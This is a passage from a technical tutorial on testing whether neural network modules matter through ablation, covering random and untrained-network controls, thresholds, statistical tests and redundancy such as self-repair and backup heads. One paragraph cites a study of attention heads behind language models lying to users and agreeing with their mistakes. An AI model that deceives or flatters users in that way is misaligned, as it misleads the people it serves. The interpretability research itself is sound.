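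Huang compared this figure with two sets of controls, each made up of 1,000 random draws of five heads:

| Heads | Average effect on new examples (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval) |
| Five heads from anywhere in the model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

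No draw in either control group had as large an effect as the selected heads. Heads from the same layers had slightly larger effects than heads in general, but layer accounts for only a small part of the result. The selected heads also had larger effects than both controls in a larger run with 500 examples and in DistilGPT2. These comparisons do not show whether the heads are specific to copying, because testing that requires a second task.

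The controls took almost no extra work because Huang had already measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads and only needed to average different sets of five. The controls therefore compare the average effects of removing one head at a time, not the effect of removing five together.

The first layer has 12 heads, three of which Huang had selected, so each draw for the layer-matched control takes three different heads from that layer's other nine. If the program chose each replacement independently, it could pick the same head more than once, and if it didn't exclude the selected heads, they could end up in their own control group.

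Matching controls by layer is less useful when testing a single head. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which leaves only 11 controls. Even if ablating the tested head does more damage than ablating any of the others, the p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083, and drawing the same 11 controls repeatedly can't reduce it.

A selected head might also have a larger effect than a random one simply because its output is larger, so matching controls by size can make the comparison fairer. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) did this for networks trained to solve differential equations from physics. They used sparse autoencoders to find patterns in the networks' activations, then removed patterns that tracked a physical quantity, such as the steepness of a shock wave. For controls, they chose patterns that did not track the quantity but changed the solution by about the same total amount.

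Removing a pattern that followed a quantity concentrated 48 to 49 percent of the change in the solution in the fifth of the domain where that quantity was largest. For the controls, the share was 21 to 26 percent, close to the 20 percent expected if the change were spread evenly. The overall changes were about equal in size, so size can't explain the difference.

### Untrained networks as a null

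A result can also come from the architecture and the inputs, without any learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the many comparisons it made. The paper argues that methods for interpreting neural networks can produce similar false findings, and proposes testing the methods on networks with random weights.

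The experimenter first calculates a statistic T on the trained network, such as the relative change after an ablation. The next step is to build B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and repeat the whole analysis on each. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as large as in the trained network) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the possible outcomes. This prevents a p-value of zero and keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level, however many random networks there are. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one of the 20 matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

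The paper applies the test to probes, simple classifiers that predict information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words they receive, so a probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

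The choice of what to randomise determines what the test can show. In a second experiment, on Pythia-160m, the paper keeps the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) and randomises only the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the locations of named places, and this fell to about 38 percent after the random blocks. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. This comparison shows what the trained blocks add to the information already in the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings too would test both together.

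Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with automated explanations. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then described what each latent responded to, and they scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. Scores were close to chance only when the researchers replaced the word embeddings with fresh noise at every position.

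The scores, however, did not reflect every difference between trained and random networks. In trained networks, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while latents in random networks usually responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not show that a network has learned anything complex, not that the explanations of trained networks are meaningless.

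Their results also suggest how to build a random network for a norm gate. Networks at their original starting weights differed more from trained networks than networks with new random weights matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights. A trained module could therefore make a larger relative change than an untrained one just because its weights have grown, and matching the mean and variance largely removes that explanation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and transfers one property of the trained weights at a time to a random layer.

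An untrained network is a poor control when the measure is accuracy. It already performs at about chance, so removing a module can hardly make it worse, and almost any damage in the trained network will look significant by comparison. Randomising only the module under test is more informative, because the rest of the network can still do the task.

A network can learn its task and still fail to beat random networks. Patil and colleagues compared each physics network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, and required it to exceed the 95th percentile of that group. Their network for the heat equation had an error of 0.1 percent, but none of its patterns followed the tested quantities more closely than the best patterns in the comparison networks did. The solution is a smooth curve, and almost any network with that architecture contains similar curves. The test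 was more informative for an equation whose solution forms a sharp shock. There, a probe explained 66 percent of the variation in one of the equation's terms, compared with 7 percent at the 95th percentile of the comparison group.

They also rejected a simpler null, which shuffled the values of a physical quantity across points in space and time. Shuffling destroys smoothness, so every smooth quantity passed the test easily. A useful null has to keep the ordinary properties that could explain the result and remove only the property being tested.

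### Random weights can still be useful

Ablating a module can break a network even if the module has learned nothing, because the rest of the network can learn to work with the module's random weights. Suppose a module multiplies its input s by a random number, −1.3, and its weights stay frozen during training. A later layer can learn to multiply the result by −0.77, which gives back s. Zeroing the module then reduces the output to zero, and replacing −1.3 with a new random number, say 0.4, changes the output from s to −0.31s.

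Larger networks behave similarly. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8 percent. It then changed one layer at a time, either returning the layer to its own weights from before training (re-initialisation) or giving it new random weights from the same distribution (re-randomisation). The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

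| Layer | Re-initialised | Re-randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Giving any layer new random weights reduced the networks to chance performance. Yet returning layer 4 to its starting weights, which erased everything it had learned, lowered performance by only 1.4 points, probably because the other layers had adapted to those particular weights. An ordinary ablation could not reveal this. These networks have no skip connections, so zeroing a layer's output cuts off all information about the input and would make every layer look essential.

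Transformers often tolerate new random weights much better. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that re-randomising a layer of GPT-2 often barely changed its predictions, and that many layers of an image transformer were similarly robust. The usual explanation is that the skip connection carries most of the signal past the layer. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) gives the same explanation for DistilBERT, a small language model whose later layers could also be randomised with little loss. A re-randomised layer still adds a non-zero vector to the stream, so it could pass a norm gate while barely affecting the model's predictions.

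Those experiments changed the weights after training. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) instead froze parts of a transformer at their random starting values and trained everything else. In one version, they froze the query and key weights, which determine the positions each attention head attends to. In another, they replaced attention with a fixed random pattern for mixing positions, which was the same for every input.

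| Test | Fully trained | Frozen query and key weights | Fixed random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value from a list (accuracy) | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens (accuracy) | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers (accuracy) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |

The frozen query and key weights worked well because a head's attention depends on both those weights and the stream they read. Earlier parts of the network could learn to write vectors that made the head attend to the right positions despite its random weights. With a fixed pattern, nothing the network learned could change where a head attended, so retrieval mostly failed. A fixed pattern was still enough for addition, because the trained layers can do the task with a fixed mix of the positions.

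The effect of freezing also depends on which part is frozen. When Dong and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers instead, retrieval accuracy stayed at 100 percent. But in a test of memorising random pairs, accuracy fell from 100 to 19 percent with the feed-forward layers frozen, and to 69 percent with the query and key weights frozen.

A frozen random module may pass an ablation test because the network depends on it. A comparison with random perturbations of the same size might not show that the module is random, since later layers may have learned to read the exact directions it writes to. To find out what training contributed to a module, an experimenter can save its starting weights, restore them after training, and measure the loss. If the module's output was zero at the start of training, this gives the same result as zero ablation.

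## Judging small changes and setting the threshold

Suppose that removing a module changes the stream by 0.8 percent. The module would count as inactive with a threshold of 1 percent but active with a threshold of 0.5 percent. Neither threshold is justified unless the experimenter knows how large a change the network can absorb at that point.

### Why 1 percent has no general meaning

In the toy network, 1 percent of the stream's norm is 0.4. Changing the second number by 0.4 changes the output by 13 percent, while changing the first number by the same amount has no effect.

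What counts as small also varies between layers. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that in Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector with a norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. The paper therefore divides each head's average output norm by the average for its layer. Marking 15 percent of the heads in one OLMo-2 model as inactive required cut-offs of 0.457, 0.435 and 0.473 for this score on three sets of questions, compared with 0.077, 0.265 and 0.109 for a score based on attention to the first token.

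Dividing by the layer average makes a threshold easier to carry from one dataset to another, but it doesn't show that the heads below the threshold are idle. A rule that always marks 15 percent of heads would do so even in a network where every head mattered. The researchers therefore zeroed the marked heads and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Using the best of their scores for each of 14 models, they could zero about 12 percent of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. Output norm relative to the layer average was the best score for eight of the models. A small norm is therefore a useful hint that a head is dispensable, if the threshold is set by testing the model's behaviour.

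### Where to anchor the threshold

The self-replacement run sets a lower limit on the changes you can interpret, because a change below the numerical noise floor could be rounding error. The spread of the size-matched null sets a second limit. If two random perturbations of the same size typically differ by 0.05 points in the damage they do, you can't detect a content effect of 0.02 points from one draw.

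The experimenter must also choose the smallest change in behaviour that matters. An engineer who wants to delete modules might accept a loss of 0.5 points, while a researcher trying to explain the network might care about a loss of 0.1. If the chosen change is smaller than the noise or the spread of the null, the experiment needs more inputs or more random draws before any threshold will work.

Kousar and Zia chose to treat content effects of up to 0.10 percentage points as negligible. In the smallest MambaVision model, the damage from a block's null varied across ten random orders, with a median standard deviation of 0.05 points and a median gap of 0.17 points between the mildest and harshest orders. The 0.10 margin is smaller than that median gap and is about 30 percent of the average damage from removing a block. They also wanted to compare the margin with the variation between training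 runs, but only one trained copy of each model was available.

An experimenter can turn a limit on behavioural change into a threshold for a norm gate by adding random perturbations of several sizes at the module's position and finding the size that reaches the limit. This threshold can differ greatly within one network. If we work back from Kousar and Zia's figures, a loss of 0.1 points corresponds to a change of roughly 8 percent of the stream's norm at MambaVision's attention blocks, but about 19 percent at the Mamba block L2B1. As with the nulls, the network may be more sensitive to changes in the module's own direction than to random ones.

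### Working modules that give small readings

Suppose module A adds (0, 0.03) to the toy stream, and a later module multiplies the second number by 100. Removing A changes the stream by less than 0.1 percent, but the output falls from 3 to 0.

Language models are more sensitive to activation changes in some directions than in others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports this from experiments that rotated activations towards various directions while keeping their norm constant. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites a similar experiment by Vardhan and Sai Teja, in which changing an activation's direction affected behaviour far more than a comparable change in its norm.

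To check for high gain, the experimenter can multiply the module's output by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, record the network's output each time, and repeat the test with random vectors of the same size. A much steeper response to the real vector than to the random ones suggests high gain. Testing several sizes is better than testing one because natural activations often sit on a plateau, where small perturbations have little effect and larger ones have a large effect.

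A module may also act strongly but rarely. If removing it changes the stream by 40 percent on one input in 200 and not at all on the others, the average change is only 0.2 percent, so it helps to look at the largest changes individually. A small test set may contain no input that triggers the module. With 100 random inputs, the chance of this is 61 percent. Reducing it to about 5 percent requires a number of inputs equal to at least three divided by the lowest frequency of interest, here 3 / 0.005 = 600.

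Removing a module can reveal a contribution that counting how often it is active would miss. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained a small network to predict how people answer syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For each syllogism, the network mixes five internal states in learned proportions. Neither state 3 nor state 5 had the largest share on any of the 13 test items. Removing state 3 changed almost nothing, but removing state 5 reduced the correlation with human answers from 0.85 to 0.55. State 5 had the largest share on 10 of the 51 training items, so a wider set of inputs would have made its role easier to see.

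Sometimes the test inputs don't activate the module. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Zeroing it made the model clearly worse at predicting the code, but an experimenter who tested only on Wikipedia would conclude that the head did nothing. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by testing on several kinds of input and reporting each separately. They can also search a large collection for the inputs on which the module's output is largest, and ablate the module on those. This can show whether the module ever matters, though not how much it matters on ordinary inputs.

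A newly added module can fail for a different reason. Engineers often set its output layer to zero at the start, so that adding the module does not disturb a network that already works. Every ablation test then gives exactly zero. Suppose the module computes y = w·u·s, where s is its input, u an inner weight and w the output weight. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to y, the gradients that training uses are

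∂L/∂w = g·u·s and ∂L/∂u = g·w·s

With w = 0, u = 2 and s = 3, the gradient for w is 6g and the gradient for u is 0. The first training step changes w, and after that u can learn too. If both weights started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the module could never learn. An ablation that changes nothing before training therefore shows that the module has no effect yet, but doesn't show that it is broken. The experimenter should check before training that the output layer's gradient is not zero, and repeat the ablation after some training.

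### Single weights with large effects

The number of weights in a component is also a poor guide to its importance. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Removing 7,000 other weights, chosen for their large size, left accuracy at 69.2 percent and perplexity at 6.08.

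The weight creates one of the massive activations described earlier, and removing it shrinks that activation by 75 percent, so this result doesn't show that a tiny change in activations did the damage. A norm gate at the right layer and token could easily detect a change that large. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the massive activation, they recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the rest of the loss had other causes.

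Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on more models. They zeroed one to six weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and this ruined the predictions of all five models they tried. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the same kind of layer and found no measurable effect. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B, whose predictions were ruined, so size alone does not identify a critical weight. Yu and colleagues had searched for spikes in activations instead, so the five unaffected models may still have critical weights that a ranking by size missed.

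The OLMo-7B results also show how much the choice of measure matters. Zeroing two weights raised the model's perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The model's answer to each question was whichever of four options it gave the lowest perplexity, and the right option can still have the lowest perplexity even when the model can no longer write a sensible sentence.

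### Accuracy, log-probability and rank

Accuracy is especially uninformative near its limits. Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* tested GPT-2 small on two tasks, one near each limit. The model got none of 200 simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its score. Its accuracy on the word-copying task was 99.5 percent. A very damaging ablation would lower that score, but a large loss of confidence might not, because an answer counts as correct whenever it is the model's first choice.

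The log-probability of the correct answer can rise or fall in both cases. It averaged −7.44 nats on addition and −0.83 on copying, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.44 on copying. Removing one of the five heads that Huang selected lowered the log-probability by about 0.41 nats on average, which would reduce a probability of 0.44 to about 0.29. If every other word had a probability below 0.29, accuracy would stay the same. Huang therefore used log-probability both to choose the heads and to test them.

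Log-probability can also mislead, because it depends both on how strongly the model favours the right answer over the others and on how confident the model is in general. For example, if three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the second is correct, its probability is 0.24. If an ablation halves every logit, that probability rises to 0.31, although the model still prefers the same wrong class.

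The earlier comparison with nulls showed that the rank of the correct class separates the two. The rank is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one, so in this example it is 1 both before and after. Kousar and Zia used log(1 + rank), which gives most weight to changes near the top. Falling from first place to second adds 0.69, while falling from 501st to 502nd adds 0.002.

Measuring by rank matters more for MambaVision than for most models, because its training on blended images and softened labels discourages confident predictions. As a result, the smallest version has an average confidence of 61 percent but is right 82 percent of the time. The freezing experiments reduced some of this underconfidence, which is why the probability of the correct class rose even as accuracy fell. Measured by rank, the content effect was at most 0.002 in any block of the smallest MambaVision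 model, compared with up to 0.051 in Swin-T.

Rank can't replace log-probability, because it has the same ceiling as accuracy. On the copying task, rank would stay at zero while the model's confidence in the right word fell from 0.44 to 0.29. Reporting accuracy, rank and log-probability together is best, with a disagreement between rank and log-probability treated as a sign that confidence has changed.

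### Testing on the same inputs

An experimenter should run the intact and ablated networks on the same inputs and compare the results input by input. Suppose an ablation makes 300 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right, out of 50,000 images, so accuracy falls by 0.2 points. McNemar's test uses only the 500 answers that changed, and measures how likely a split at least this uneven would be if changes in either direction were equally likely. The difference of 100 is about 4.5 times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the networks were run on two separate sets of 50,000 images, with an accuracy of about 82 percent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.24 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance.

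For measures that are not simply right or wrong, Kousar and Zia used a paired bootstrap. They drew 50,000 images at random from the original 50,000, allowing repeats, and recalculated the effect from the intact, ablated and null results for those images. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the recalculated effects as the confidence interval.

A tiny p-value shows that accuracy fell, but not why. For block L2B4, McNemar's test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁸, even though the nulls lowered accuracy at least as much as the real ablation.

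### Many modules and repeated looks

If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any effect, testing each at the 5 percent level would make about seven of them look active. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. In a test of 12 blocks, for example, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

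In the smallest MambaVision model, five of the 12 blocks had a 95 percent interval for the content effect that excluded zero, but only one remained significant after Holm's correction. The second-smallest p-value was about 0.028, which would pass an ordinary test but is well above Holm's threshold for it, 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. Correction reduces the risk of calling idle modules active but raises the risk of overlooking working ones. A strict correction is therefore not the cautious choice for an experimenter who plans to delete every module that fails the test.

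Looking at the results repeatedly and stopping when they seem convincing causes a similar problem, because each look is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter looks. After 1,000 runs, the simplest confidence sequence gives a score between 0 and 1 a margin of error of 0.095, compared with 0.043 if the experimenter had fixed the number of runs in advance. Asiaee also gives a version that adapts to how much the scores vary, which needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in the experiments.

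Alternatively, the experimenter can decide beforehand how much data to use. Huang tested whether the five selected heads mattered more for copying than for addition and got a p-value of 0.078. Huang then committed to a single larger run with 500 examples, rather than adding examples until the p-value fell below 0.05. The difference shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 nats, and the p-value rose to 0.274.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "inactive"

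A test can fail to find an effect because there is none, because there were too few inputs, or because the measure was already near its limit. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studies attention heads that may support both lying and agreeing with a user's mistakes. It reports three kinds of intervention on six models, with a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Mean ablation had no significant effect in three models, although at least one of the other interventions did in each of them. In Qwen3-8B, the behaviour already occurred at the maximum rate, and in Llama-3.3-70B the starting rate was only 3.5 percent. In Llama-3.1-70B, the ablation covered less than 1 percent of the heads.

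Confidence intervals show whether a nonsignificant effect is negligible or still unknown. In the smallest MambaVision model, neither L2B0 nor L2B2 had a significant content effect. The 95 percent interval for L2B2 ran from −0.090 to +0.071 points, which rules out any effect larger than the 0.10 margin, so its effect could reasonably be called negligible. The interval for L2B0 ran from −0.024 to +0.186, so its effect could be zero or nearly twice the margin.

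Equivalence testing turns this reasoning into a rule. The experimenter fixes a margin in advance and calls the effect negligible only if its whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside that margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the method combines two tests at the 5 percent level, one against effects above the margin's upper limit and one against effects below its lower limit. With too little data, the interval is too wide to fit inside the margin, so the experimenter can't conclude that the module is idle.

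Kousar and Zia set their margin of 0.10 points after a pilot with one random order per block and before the main runs with ten. The range of −0.044 to +0.016 points given earlier for the smallest MambaVision model is such a 90 percent interval and lies well inside the margin. For the largest model, the interval was +0.016 to +0.058, which also lies inside the margin but excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant but too small to matter by the chosen standard. Both intervals are for averages over blocks, so they do not show that each block's effect is within the margin.

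### Scaling the content effect by the damage

MambaVision's blocks meet a fixed margin easily because removing one does so little damage. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculate a content share for each model:

R = √( Σ max(C_b² − v_b, 0) / Σ d_b² )

For each block b, C_b is the content effect, d_b is the damage from the real ablation, and v_b is the sampling variance of C_b. Squaring makes random errors of either sign positive, so they would add up if v_b were not subtracted. R is near 0 when the nulls reproduce the damage from ablating each block, and near 1 when the content effects are as large as the damage.

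Suppose a network has two blocks, and removing them one at a time lowers its score by 0.3 and 0.4 points. Their content effects are 0.1 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.05. R is √(0.045 / 0.25), or about 0.42. If all the effects and standard errors were ten times smaller, R would be the same.

| Model | R in accuracy (95% interval) | R expected from noise alone | R in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
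| MambaVision, smallest | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.31) | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| MambaVision, medium | 0.42 (0.25 to 0.61) | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision, largest | 0.25 (0.00 to 0.46) | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Swin-T | 0.24 (0.22 to 0.26) | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94) | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.97 |

The noise column gives the value that sampling error would produce without the correction. Measured by accuracy, about the same share of the damage depends on content in the smallest MambaVision model as in Swin-T, although the total damage is much smaller in the MambaVision model. Measured by rank, the share is clearly lower in that model than in Swin-T. For the largest MambaVision model, the share measured by accuracy is indistinguishable from noise.

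R ignores the sign of the content effect, so a null that does far too much damage also raises R. DeiT-Small's first attention layer makes the largest contribution to its R of 0.91. The shuffled null was suspiciously harsh in that layer, so 0.91 probably overstates how much of the damage came from lost content.

R describes a whole model, and the same ratio for a single module is often too unstable to use. Removing L2B1 causes 0.084 points of damage, and the 95 percent interval for its content effect runs from −0.111 to +0.068 points. Even if the damage were known exactly, that interval would run from −132 to +81 percent of it.

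## Testing for redundancy when removal changes little

A module may be doing useful work even when an experiment shows convincingly that removing it does no harm. Another module may do the same job all the time (duplication) or take over only when the first is missing (active backup). In both cases, removing one module at a time can leave behaviour unchanged, so the experimenter needs tests that intervene on at least two modules.

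### Duplication and backup in the toy network

As an example of duplication, suppose modules A and C each add (0, 3) to the toy stream, and the output is the second number, capped at 3. The intact stream is (40, 6) and the output is 3. Removing either module leaves (40, 3), which changes the stream by 7.4 percent but doesn't change the output. Removing both leaves (40, 0), and the output falls to 0.

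Suppose instead that C is an active backup that runs after A and adds (0, 3) only when the second number is zero. In the intact network, A supplies the 3 and C adds nothing. Without A, the stream is (40, 0) just before C and (40, 3) just after it. A gate that reads the stream before C records a 7.5 percent change, while one that reads it after C records none.

| Test | Duplication | Active backup |
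|---|---|---|
| Output after removing A, C, or both | 3, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Change in the stream after C when A is removed | 7.4% | 0% |
| What C adds with A present, and with A removed | (0, 3), (0, 3) | (0, 0), (0, 3) |
| Output with A removed and C frozen at its intact output | 3 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5 percent, a gate after C would pass A under duplication, even though removing A doesn't change the output. Under active backup, the same gate would fail A, even though A supplies the intact network's whole output.

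The outputs in the first row are identical, so removal alone can't distinguish the two cases, even when the experimenter removes both modules together. To tell them apart, the experimenter removes A and freezes C's activation at its value from the intact run, as in the last row, so that C cannot respond to the loss. If the output now falls, C was acting as a backup. If it stays the same, C was already supplying what the output needs.

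Duplication can also make a transplant and a removal give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves this with a two-module example. Suppose the network answers yes if the sum of the modules' contributions is positive and no if it is negative. On one input each module contributes −0.5, so the sum is −1 and the answer is no. On another input each contributes 1. Removing one module on the first input leaves −0.5, and the answer is still no. Replacing that module's contribution with the 1 from the other input gives 0.5, and the answer changes to yes. The same is true of the other module, although neither module responds to a change in the other. The pattern is therefore a sign of redundancy, but it doesn't show that a backup took over.

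### Sharing the credit between modules

In both toy networks, removing A or C alone does 0 damage and removing both does 3, so the single effects explain none of the joint damage. Shapley values, from game theory, divide the joint damage among the modules. Each module's value is the average damage its removal adds across every order in which the modules could be removed.

If v is the damage from removing a set of modules, A's share is

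½ · [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ · [v(A and C) − v(C)] = ½ · 0 + ½ · 3 = 1.5

C's share is also 1.5. The shares always add up to the joint damage, and a module that never makes a difference gets zero. But the calculation requires measuring the damage from removing every subset of modules. There are 4,096 subsets for 12 blocks and far too many to test for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, so an experimenter would have to sample removal orders at random for the heads.

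Shapley shares also don't show what happens in the intact network. C gets 1.5 both under active backup, where it normally adds nothing, and under duplication, where it is always active.

### How researchers found self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described backup heads in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes the sentences about Mary and John. Working back from the output, the researchers found heads that detect the repeated name, heads that stop later heads from attending to it, and "name movers", which copy the remaining name to the output. When they removed the name movers, other heads that did not normally copy the name began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers.

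One suspected cause of this self-repair was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary, because they found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without it. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the predicted word, while most other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

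McGrath and colleagues also found that later layers can partly offset a removal without taking over the missing layer's role. Late feed-forward layers often lower the score of the word the model is about to predict, an effect they call erasure. When an attention layer that raises that score is missing, the feed-forward layers lower it less. Suppose a module D in the toy network subtracts whatever A writes. The output is 0 with or without A, but D is not a backup, because it never supplies what A supplied. If both modules are removed, the output stays at 0 with erasure but falls from 3 to 0 with an active backup.

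In the middle layers, the Hydra effect and the weaker erasure together restored about 70 percent of the score lost through ablation. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation in this compensation. McGrath and colleagues point out that networks may compensate most for important components, so a ranking by ablation damage can place those components too low. Compensation is usually incomplete, however, so the ranking still contains some information.

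In 2024, Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. They measure self-repair as the part of a removed head's direct effect that is not lost from the final logit. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it was close to zero, and on others it was larger than the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head. An average over many texts can therefore hide both the tokens where the model depends strongly on the head and those where it overcorrects for the head's removal.

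Some of this repair comes from the rescaling by normalisation layers described earlier. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They capped the share on each token between 0 and 100 percent to avoid extreme values, and treat the estimate as a rough indication. To limit the rescaling effect, they suggest freezing the normalisation divisors or avoiding zero ablation.

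Another part of the repair came from a few feed-forward neurons that erased less when the head was missing. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases studied. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for more than 16 percent of the tokens on which repair was strongest. Searching for backups on one kind of prompt may therefore miss those that operate on another kind.

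The label "backup" is also specific to a task. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2's backup name movers copy names even in the intact model. They suggest that many layers refine a shared guess, so a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. In support, they found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. But there is evidence against this as a general rule. For example, the model does not seem to compensate when heads that attend to the previous word are removed.

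### Conditional Co-Ablation

A backup that does almost nothing in the intact network is hard to find by testing modules one at a time. The method of Gong and colleagues, called Conditional Co-Ablation, measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a set of modules already known to matter. If S is that set and u is the candidate, the score is

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_(S and u)) − E(z_0 − z_u)

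where z_0 is the intact network's logits, the other z's are the logits after removing the modules named, and E is the output-weighted norm described earlier. A high score means that u matters more once S has gone.

In the toy network, the squared change in the output can serve as E. With S = {A}, removing the backup C has an effect of 0 when A is present and 9 when A is gone, so C scores 9. A module that never affects the output scores 0. The eraser D scores −9 because removing it changes the output by 3 when A is present and by 0 when A is gone. C also scores 9 under duplication, so a high score shows that two modules can replace each other but not which kind of redundancy they have.

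#### Why the intact network can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant module can look exactly alike in the intact network. In their construction, the logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here q is 1 while the set S is present and 0 after it is removed, b is the activation of the backup, and w is a change in the logits that favours some words over others. An irrelevant module n does not appear in the formula. Both b and n equal 1 in the intact network.

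While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing either the backup or n changes nothing, and the gradient of the logits with respect to either activation is zero. Since the two modules also have the same activation, any score computed only from activation, gradient and ablation effect is the same for both. Once S is removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. Removing the backup then removes w, while removing n still changes nothing.

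The proof applies to scores computed for each module separately. Comparing modules with one another can still reveal a backup without removing anything. Gong and colleagues ranked heads in GPT-2 small by how closely their output sizes correlated with those of the name movers, and this ranking found the known backups nearly as well as their own method did. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name did slightly better still, but it requires knowing what the backups are supposed to do.

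#### What happens to the name movers

Gong and colleagues measured behaviour in GPT-2 small by the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names. This margin was 2.57 in the intact model, and the table shows how much it fell when they removed the three name movers and the eight known backups.

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
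| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks dispensable when removed alone, but removing both caused a loss 1.9 times the sum of the two separate losses. Removing a random set of eleven heads together caused about the same loss as the sum from removing each head separately.

Treating the name movers and the backups as two units gives them Shapley shares of 0.64 and 0.66. In the intact model, though, the name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin and the backups only 0.57. The nearly equal shares are a reasonable guide to what the model could lose, but a poor description of which heads normally contribute most to the margin.

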